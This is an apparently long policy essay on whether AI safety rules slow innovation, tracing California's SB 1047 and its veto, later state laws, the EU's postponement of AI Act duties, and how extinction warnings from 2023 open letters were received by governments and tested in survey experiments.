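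To show that legal duties reduce innovation, researchers need to compare companies subject to a rule with similar ones that are not. French firms take on many extra duties under labour law when they reach 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below that size, apparently because growing would bring the duties. It estimated the national loss at a little over 5 percent of innovation. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) concluded that the European Union's privacy law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared.

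Both studies are good evidence that rules can suppress innovation, including rules that people support for other reasons. Neither examined rules on the largest AI models. Those rules are recent and apply to only a handful of companies, so researchers have few cases to compare. The app study also measured what users lost in apps but not what they gained in privacy.

Whether a safety rule leaves a country worse off depends on its benefits as well as its costs. Suppose a rule delays a product by three months, and the product is worth $4 billion a year to its users. The delay costs them $1 billion. If the rule also lowers the chance of a $200 billion disaster by one percentage point, it saves $2 billion on average and is worth having. If it lowers the chance by only a tenth of a point, it costs five times what it saves. People who disagree about AI rules often disagree about how much the rules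 reduce the chance of disaster, which nobody can measure well.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about a technology's dangers over time, and finds that gradual adoption is usually best. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. The result depends on those assumptions about damage, which a critic of AI rules would dispute.

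### Andreessen's case for speed

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the accelerationist case in two essays in 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World* he argued that more intelligence improves nearly everything people care about, from medicine to science. He divided supporters of AI rules into "Baptists", who sincerely fear the technology, and "bootleggers", who expect the rules to protect their businesses from competition. He thought the bootleggers usually win. He proposed letting large companies, start-ups and open-source developers all build as fast as they can, and using AI against the harms it causes.

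*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is more extreme. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," Andreessen wrote, and he called it a form of murder when people die because an AI that could have saved them was delayed. He named the precautionary principle as an enemy and blamed it for holding back nuclear power.

Germany's nuclear phase-out is a good example of a policy that was meant to protect people but probably killed more of them than it saved. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2019) estimated that closing reactors cost the country about $12 billion a year. Most of that came from roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year, because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity and polluted the air. Anyone who proposes to delay a useful technology should have to consider such losses.

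But the German study compared a known technology with a known substitute, and Andreessen has no such figures for AI. Some delays would lead to deaths, for instance if a rule held up a model that finds new antibiotics, but a rule that held up a dangerous model and left antibiotic research alone would not. His argument about bootleggers also applies to investors who profit when there are no rules. His partner Martin Casado told Fortune (2024) that as a venture capitalist "clearly I've got a bias".

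### What SB 1047 required and what its opponents said it required

Andreessen Horowitz had a chance to use these arguments in 2024 against Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced in California. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as a chemical or biological weapon that causes mass casualties, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that causes at least $500 million of damage. Developers of covered models would have had to:

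- secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol before starting to train it;
- test it before release, take reasonable care to install safeguards, and hold it back if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and send the state's attorney general a signed statement of compliance;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours and let employees raise concerns without retaliation.

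For a first violation that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Opponents of SB 1047 often described the bill as harsher than it was. The table compares four of their claims with the bill's text. The middle column relies on the successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) and on Lovely's *Lies and deception*, an openly partisan attack on the campaign against the bill.

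| Claim | Bill when opponents made the claim | Bill as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse | Developers had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which requires a wilful falsehood | No perjury clause |
| Developers must prove that a model cannot possibly cause harm | "Reasonable assurance", which the text distinguished from certainty | Reasonable care |
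| A "kill switch" would end open-source AI | No duty to shut down copies outside the developer's control | The same, in clearer words |
| Start-ups would bear the burden | $100 million threshold for new models, none in dollars for modifying covered ones | A further $10 million threshold for modifying covered models |

The claim about jail was false, and the claim about proof was close to the opposite of what the bill stated. The other two contain some truth. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would still have had to take reasonable care that copies did not pose an unreasonable risk. It could not monitor or recall them, so publishing might have become legally riskier than keeping the model private. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, made this more careful version of the objection, warning that the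 bill would push developers towards closed models and so reduce competition.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected to the bill in a letter to Wiener on 2 August, pointing out that many AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million and that smaller companies would have to hire outside lawyers. However, a company that spends $100 million on training one model can probably afford outside lawyers. The firm also wrote that at least three existing models exceeded a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold applied to fine-tuning, the further training of a model already covered by the bill. The models the firm named, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, had used that much computation in their original training, for which the threshold was more than three times as high.

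The letter argued more convincingly that fixed computing thresholds go out of date. The firm cited export controls from the 1990s on "supercomputers" less powerful than today's smartphones. SB 1047 dealt with this by applying its computing threshold only when training also cost more than $100 million, adjusted for inflation. As computation became cheaper, a developer could use more of it without reaching that sum.

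Andreessen Horowitz predicted that developers would leave California, citing Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which had moved their headquarters to Texas. Companies move for many reasons, including taxes and housing costs. Wiener said the bill would still apply to developers who left, while Andreessen Horowitz argued that a state law applies only to conduct within the state. The bill's text did not settle the question, so the courts would have had to decide.

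### Who paid for the campaign and how its claims spread

According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, Andreessen Horowitz set up stopsb1047.com, which had a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. Y Combinator organised the start-ups' letter containing the claim about jail. Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied against the bill or belonged to trade groups that did, though members do not always share their group's position. Lovely adds that Andreessen Horowitz hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist.

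Public filings don't show how much the whole campaign against SB 1047 cost. Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California between July and September 2024, its highest quarterly figure in the state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). LAist found that Google's filing listed more than 30 bills without dividing the spending among them. Much of the money paid for advertisements against two bills that would have made technology companies fund journalism, CalMatters (2024) reported, so the full $10.7 million should not be counted as the cost of defeating SB 1047.

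The bill's supporters were organised too. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* names three advocacy groups as co-sponsors, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

Lovely and *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary* trace the opponents' arguments from Andreessen Horowitz to the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, then to members of Congress and to Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Li wrote in Fortune that the kill switch would devastate open-source AI. She did not disclose that Andreessen Horowitz was an investor in her company. Pelosi cited both Li and the members of Congress when she opposed the bill.

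Finally, in its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might leave California and cited Pelosi's opposition. By then, senior Democrats were making an argument that had begun with an investor, and other Democrats had more reason to trust them than to trust the investor.

The earlier links are less certain. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that they had consulted their committee's scientists and engineers, and they made arguments that were not in the campaign's slogans. They thought the tests needed to carry out the law barely existed, and that controls on the physical materials for weapons would work better. They also liked parts of the bill, including its whistleblower protections and public reporting. They may have reached most of their conclusions independently of Andreessen Horowitz.

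OpenAI's letter warned that SB 1047 would "slow the pace of innovation" and asked for federal rules instead. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). This was slightly unfair, because the company did object to state officials enforcing rules on weapons risks. But the three bills in Congress it said it supported would have backed a federal safety institute, shared research resources and paid for education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required a company to test a model before releasing it.

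### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

The campaign had affected the bill before it reached Newsom. In August 2024 legislators removed the perjury clause and a proposed Frontier Model Division. The bill had also prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can" cause critical harm, and legislators changed "can" to "will". Andreessen Horowitz had attacked the perjury clause two weeks earlier, but Anthropic had also asked for many of the changes. Both houses then passed the bill by 29 August, so opponents had only the governor left to persuade.

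Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave these reasons:

- The bill covered models according to their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.
- It could therefore give the public "a false sense of security".
- It ignored whether anyone was using a model for critical decisions or in high-risk settings, and applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions.
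- It lacked a basis in empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Innovation is a minor theme of the message. Newsom began by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He warned that focusing on large models might curtail innovation, and ended by saying that rules should not unnecessarily thwart the technology's promise. He did not mention jail, kill switches or start-ups. He also rejected the main argument of OpenAI's letter, that states should leave national security risks to the federal government, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

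Newsom's main reasons for the veto resemble those of the more careful opponents. Lofgren and Eshoo had complained of a weak evidence base. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) had called the bill's regulation of model development a fundamental flaw. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener replied that Newsom's veto message criticized the bill for going both too far and not far enough. The two complaints are consistent, since a rule based on size can cover harmless uses of large models and miss dangerous small ones. But Newsom's complaint about small models suggested regulating more companies, the opposite of what the start-ups' letter had asked for.

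Newsom's veto message was a public justification, and he may have had other reasons. At a conference on 17 September, less than two weeks before he decided, he used the campaign's argument, saying he worried about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers. Those remarks are better evidence of the campaign's influence than anything in the message, but they do not show that he would have signed the bill without the campaign. Lofgren, Eshoo and Pelosi were senior members of his party, and he had national ambitions, so he had political reasons to listen to them whatever he thought of their arguments.

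So the trade-off claim probably contributed to the veto, mainly by mobilising influential people against the bill and making a veto politically easy. Newsom did not cite the campaign's false claims about the bill's text among his reasons. Afterwards CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him and said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation", a much simpler reason than the ones he gave.

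### Regulation recast as a barrier

The AI Now Institute regards SB 1047 as a turning point. In its account, AI companies spent 2023 telling governments that they wanted regulation, while officials worried about existential risk and let industry help write voluntary standards. When California proposed SB 1047, a narrow but binding law, much of the industry fought it, and the fight "opened the floodgates for pitting regulation against innovation". The Trump administration then made this view official policy. It described foreign regulation as an economic attack on American companies and treated support for the industry, such as help with energy supply, as the proper role of government.

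AI Now's best evidence is the change in what companies asked for. Fifteen months after Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a state bill that did not even require licences. OpenAI could answer that it had always wanted a federal agency. Anthropic also opposed the bill at first, then wrote after legislators amended it that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". AI Now accuses Anthropic of waffling, but the amendments were a good reason to change its position.

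The account is weaker on causes. Republicans had promised deregulation for decades and would probably have revoked President Biden's order on AI if California had never debated SB 1047. AI Now itself mentions that the Trump administration continued antitrust cases against Google and Meta, so the administration did not simply do what the industry wanted.

### Attempts to stop states from regulating AI

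If state laws slow innovation, one remedy is a federal law that overrides them, known as pre-emption. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, credits an unlikely coalition. Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Trump, helped to organise opposition by calling the ban a giveaway to Silicon Valley. The ban had more support than the vote suggests, because some of its backers gave up once they knew they would lose. The argument that safety rules slow innovation had helped to defeat one state's bill, but it was not enough to pass a ban covering every state.

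Republican leaders failed to attach pre-emption of state AI laws to a defence bill later that year. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order stating that AI companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. It also threatened some states' broadband funding. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, but states may hesitate to pass new ones if they expect a lawsuit.

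The industry had good access to the people making these decisions. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that White House officials and senior Republican aides regularly call the firm before anyone else outside government when considering moves that affect AI companies. Marc Andreessen sits on Trump's council of science advisers and on Meta's board, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Marc Andreessen*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Washington lobbying firms earned a record of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. Not all of that money was spent opposing rules, since Anthropic, which has supported some of them, was among the companies whose spending rose most.

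Companies have also paid to reach voters. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Facebook helped fund, has advertised since 2020 against rules on American technology companies, often warning that such rules would help China. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other donors launched a super PAC, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future favours a single national standard over separate state laws.

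Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who was running for Congress, as its first target. Bores had sponsored an AI safety bill in the Assembly. Some of the advertisements against him attacked his earlier work for Palantir and that company's contracts with immigration authorities, and did not mention his bill. Votes lost to such advertisements would not show whether voters believe that safety rules slow innovation, but other legislators might still conclude that sponsoring such rules can hurt their campaigns. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, Public First Action, so candidates who favour AI rules have wealthy backers too.

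### The state laws that passed

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that experts would help the state develop rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They included Li, who had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which has chapters on transparency and on reporting adverse events, and treats guardrails and innovation as aims to pursue together. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators had to choose between acting early on limited evidence, which might prove unnecessary, and waiting for better evidence, which might leave society unprepared.

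Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It also revives SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster, but leaves out that bill's compulsory audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Legislators narrowed SB 53 further before passing it. According to analysts for the California State Assembly, amendments removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers and simplified what companies must disclose.

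SB 53 still uses the amount of computation to decide which models it covers, a test Newsom had criticised in SB 1047. He could argue that a duty to publish needs less justification than a duty to withhold a model. Either way, he signed the bill, which shows that he did not think safety rules as such would ruin the industry. The law has been in force since January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. This is evidence against the strongest warnings that AI companies would leave California, but SB 53 is so much lighter than SB 1047 that its effects cannot show what the earlier bill would have done.

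New York's legislature passed Bores's bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, days after Trump's executive order, but only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. They dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Developers must still publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

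Illinois regulated particular uses of AI. In August 2025 Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that prohibits companies from offering AI therapy and limits how licensed therapists may use AI. An earlier law against discrimination by AI in hiring took effect in January 2026. Both laws come closer than SB 1047 to what Newsom asked for in his veto message, because they apply to sensitive decisions regardless of the model's size.

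Pre-emption failed in 2025 and these laws passed, which shows that the trade-off claim does not prevent regulation. It seems to have had more effect on what the laws in California and New York require. Legislators kept the duties to disclose and report, which cost companies relatively little, and dropped those that could have stopped a release.

### The EU's revision of its AI Act

The European Union had already passed a much broader law. Its AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess borrowers. Providers must manage risks, document their systems and make human oversight possible. Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later.

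Arguments about competitiveness began to gain influence within months of the AI Act's passage. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report for the European Commission on why Europe's economy was falling behind. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and argued that the burden fell hardest on young companies. In February 2025 the Commission withdrew a planned directive on liability for AI. AI Now attributes the new mood to electoral shifts to the right, security concerns and pressure from Trump. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, and in September Draghi called for a pause in its high-risk rules.

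The Commission proposed a revision, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties for high-risk AI would have applied, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Omnibus postponed those duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from December 2026.

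The sequence fits the view that competitiveness arguments caused the delay, but the Commission also had a practical reason. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and some governments had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. A company that must prove its hiring software is accurate enough, without an agreed test of accuracy, may spend a lot of money on the wrong thing. Lofgren and Eshoo had made the same objection to SB 1047. A legislator who strongly supported the high-risk rules could have voted to postpone them for this reason alone.

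Other parts of the proposal help distinguish between the two explanations. The Commission wanted to extend relief meant for small businesses, such as simpler documentation, to somewhat larger companies, which a wish to reduce costs could explain but late standards could not. However, the Omnibus did not postpone the duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. For the most powerful models, these duties include testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents, so they are the part of the AI Act closest to SB 1047. They would have been an obvious target if the competitiveness argument had persuaded European governments that safety rules for advanced AI were too costly.

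A month before the Commission published its proposal, Tran called the AI Act a "diluted compromise" under pressure from lobbyists, member states and American trade policy. This fits the high-risk rules better than the rules for general-purpose models. Whether the high-risk rules are only late or permanently weaker depends on what happens when the standards are ready. Another postponement after that would be much harder to explain without the argument about competitiveness.

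## Warnings of human extinction and their reception by governments since 2023

In 2023, within months of two open letters, several governments took up the concern that AI might kill everyone. Competitiveness became the main concern in Brussels only later. Fear of extinction gives people a strong reason to slow AI down, so these warnings seem opposed to the claim that nobody can stop it, but critics argue that they help the AI industry.

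### What the two letters asked for

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI launched GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, released the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) for signature. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI.

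Much of the letter was about more immediate dangers than extinction. Of its four opening questions, one was about propaganda and another about job losses. The other two were about whether to build nonhuman minds that might replace people and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The signatories wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They also rejected the idea that AI development is inevitable, pointing out that society had paused other technologies, such as human cloning.

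More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

All three signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, released on 30 May 2023. It is a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. An executive could sign it without promising to do anything. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, headed the list. Of the first 50 signatories, 21 worked for technology companies and 21 for universities or research institutes. The rest included a member of Congress and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Meta's leaders did not sign, according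 to CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

CAIS said it wanted to make worries about human extinction from AI easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, it hoped to bring the risk "further into the overton window", the range of ideas considered acceptable in political debate. CAIS was openly trying to change what officials could say without embarrassment, and it succeeded in this within weeks.

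### How the wording reached heads of government

In June 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat comparable to nuclear war. He added that generative AI must not distract the world from the damage digital technology was already doing. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, quoted the CAIS sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament that September. She also proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the UN's panel on climate change, according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2023). The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the CAIS sentence in October.

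These leaders' wording is distinctive enough to identify its source, but it doesn't show whether the CAIS statement changed their minds. Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei on 24 May, six days before CAIS released the statement, and his office's account of the meeting already mentioned existential threats. He may have taken the idea from the executives and later found the statement convenient to quote.

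The Future of Life Institute claimed in a press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), that its letter had started the global conversation about AI risk. It listed what had followed, including a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed many politicians, who would probably have held hearings without the letter. The letter did not bring about the six-month pause it called for, which senators were calling unrealistic by May. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, which he thought were caught in a "race to the bottom".

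Expert networks gave the warnings a more lasting way to reach governments. Bengio signed both letters, and the British government then chose him to lead an international scientific report on AI safety. In October 2024 the European Commission appointed him to chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026). An adviser in such a post can influence the details of rules long after the press has stopped covering a letter. However, Bengio was among the most cited computer scientists in the world, so the British government and the Commission might have chosen him even if he had signed neither letter.

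Donors paid for much of the organising behind the two letters. Open Philanthropy, which also funded research on China at RAND and CSET, gave the Center for AI Safety millions of dollars, and Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Without such money, the two groups might have had no staff to collect and verify signatures. The grants are not evidence that donors chose the wording or timing of either letter.

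Journalists concentrated on the most famous signatories. CAIS headed its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn", but DW headlined its article *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). On the same day, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. MIT Technology Review's *What's changed since the "pause AI" letter six months ago?* (2023) described the FLI letter as signed by famous people such as Musk, Wozniak and Bengio. The executives' prominence made both letters newsworthy, but it also made the warnings easy to mistake for an industry campaign.

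### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration also covered bias and privacy, and did not mention extinction. Von der Leyen (2023) said in her speech there, *Remarks of President von der Leyen*, that she did not know how close the world was to machines that can reason, and urged governments to act fast. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test advanced models. The institutes were a much more substantial result than a quotation in a speech, because they had staff, budgets and, by agreement with the companies, access to some models before release.

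A committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee considered catastrophic risks less likely but would not rule them out.

By the next full leaders' summit, held in Paris in February 2025, governments were talking much more about investment. The French called it the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used it to promote €109 billion of planned spending on AI in France. The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement on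 inclusive and sustainable AI.

Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and told it to test models and guard against burdensome foreign regulation.

The institutes' work changed less than their names. The American center was still supposed to examine whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. *The Stories We Govern By* describes the British institute as studying loss of control and deception by models, along with misuse and other harms that people can already observe. Officials had mostly stopped speaking of extinction, but some were still paying researchers to look for capabilities that might lead to it.

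The Paris summit took place three weeks after Trump took office and DeepSeek released R1, both on the same day, and at a time when European leaders were worried about growth. There is no sign that governments stopped speaking of extinction because new evidence had shown it to be less likely. The retreat from such warnings was also incomplete, since the heads of AI companies were calling for slower development in 2026.

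### The charge that extinction warnings serve the industry

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, accuses AI executives of advertising enormous future dangers. He argues that this makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it. He considers this a new strategy, different from that of the American tobacco executives who met in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He admits that AI executives are unlikely to have planned theirs in a secret meeting, and thinks they simply noticed how well the story worked.

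He offers four pieces of evidence:

- **The pause.** None of the executives who called for it paused. Musk did start xAI in the same year, which is hard to reconcile with his signature. But the leaders of the companies that a pause would have hurt most never signed.
- **Earlier government documents.** American papers from 2016 and European ones from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. However, a White House report of October 2016 did describe superintelligent machines that could leave humans extinct, and decided that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. Officials knew the idea before 2023 and did not take it seriously.
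- **Von der Leyen's speech.** She praised voluntary American rules moments after the extinction quotation, and later pushed to weaken the AI Act. But in the same speech she asked legislators to adopt the Act "as soon as possible", as Mangin reported for Agence Europe. Legislators agreed on it that December, including its rules on discrimination. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus nearly two years after that, and its reasons were competitiveness and late standards.
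- **The hyperloop.** Kayser-Bril says that Musk promoted this imaginary transport system in 2013 to derail a high-speed railway in California. Even if he did, that is evidence about one signatory, and the state began building the railway in 2015.

Another version of the charge is about how people who warn of extinction describe AI. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, drawn from two academic databases. Many of the papers defined AI by comparing it with humans or by attributing consciousness and motives to it, and few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Readers of such papers could easily come to see AI as an independent force. But Bareis and colleagues deliberately excluded blogs and books, where they acknowledge most of the debate takes place, so their sample is a poor guide to what politicians read.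 They also claim that Marc Andreessen and his allies helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, although Andreessen has spent years attacking people who worry about it.

The usual reply to the claim that extinction warnings are publicity is that many of the people who give them do not profit from AI and ask for limits on it, as in the FLI letter. CAIS's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, which Hinton, Bengio and even Musk supported and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. A company that merely wanted publicity would take a strange risk by telling legislators that its product might cause human extinction. Kayser-Bril himself notes that the nuclear industry never tried this.

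The reply is more convincing for the academics than for the executives. OpenAI's chief executive signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and 15 months later his company opposed a bill on catastrophic risks. The line between campaigners and companies is also not always clear. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI, led Anthropic's first large round of investment in 2021. This gave him a stake in the company, though he may have invested because he feared careless developers.

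Companies can also benefit from the claim that extinction warnings are a distraction. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate challenges. Meta published the weights of its models, and rules aimed at catastrophic misuse could have made that harder.

Whether AI could cause extinction is a separate question. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar* objects that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Critics therefore need a better argument than that the danger is speculative, although this reasoning does not show how likely extinction is.

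### Whether rival accounts treat AI's course as fixed

Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev, who wrote *The Stories We Govern By*, think that the warring camps share a mistake. They compared one manifesto from each of three:

- *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity unless governments stop its development;
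- Andreessen's manifesto for technological acceleration;
- the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies harm to marginalised communities.

Oldenburg and Papyshev examined each text's vision of the future, its values, its view of science, and how much power it leaves to people. They concluded that all three texts present AI's future as fixed unless readers adopt the remedy proposed. MIRI wants governments to build an international "off switch", Andreessen wants free markets, and DAIR wants communities to take part in research and refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that this framing leaves out more ordinary policies, such as monitoring AI in use and adjusting the rules.

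But a future is not fixed if people can change it by acting. MIRI expects disaster on the present course and asks governments to change course, so it rejects both the claim that the course is fixed and the claim that acting is futile. DAIR says outright that people can decide not to build a technology. The description of the future as fixed fits Andreessen somewhat better, although he too fears that regulators could slow progress. Oldenburg and Papyshev do show that each group offers its readers very few choices. They examined only one text per camp, so they cannot show how common this is, and they state that they did not study how such ideas reach policymakers.

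### Whether extinction warnings distract people

The distraction charge implies that people who hear about extinction should become less concerned about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results.

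One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

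The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. This gives some support to the complaint that such warnings make AI look more powerful. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. Adjusted P values account for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a result with a value below 0.05 as more than chance.

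| Study | Participants | Rating of immediate harms | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 2, May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2, May 2024 | The same | Impact, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3, June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3, June 2024 | The same | Capability, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
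| 3, June 2024 | The same | Likelihood, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3, June 2024 | The same | Impact, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes suggests that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who read the headlines thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger third study. Allowing for the margin of error, the third study's figures imply an effect between roughly −0.2 and +0.4, so the headlines could still have had a small distracting effect, but probably not one as large as in the second study. The comparison is imperfect because participants in the second study rated one statement of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them.

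Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. But Hoes and Gilardi did not test the effect of years of coverage, and their participants could rate every danger highly, while a legislature with time for only one AI bill has to prioritize some dangers over others.

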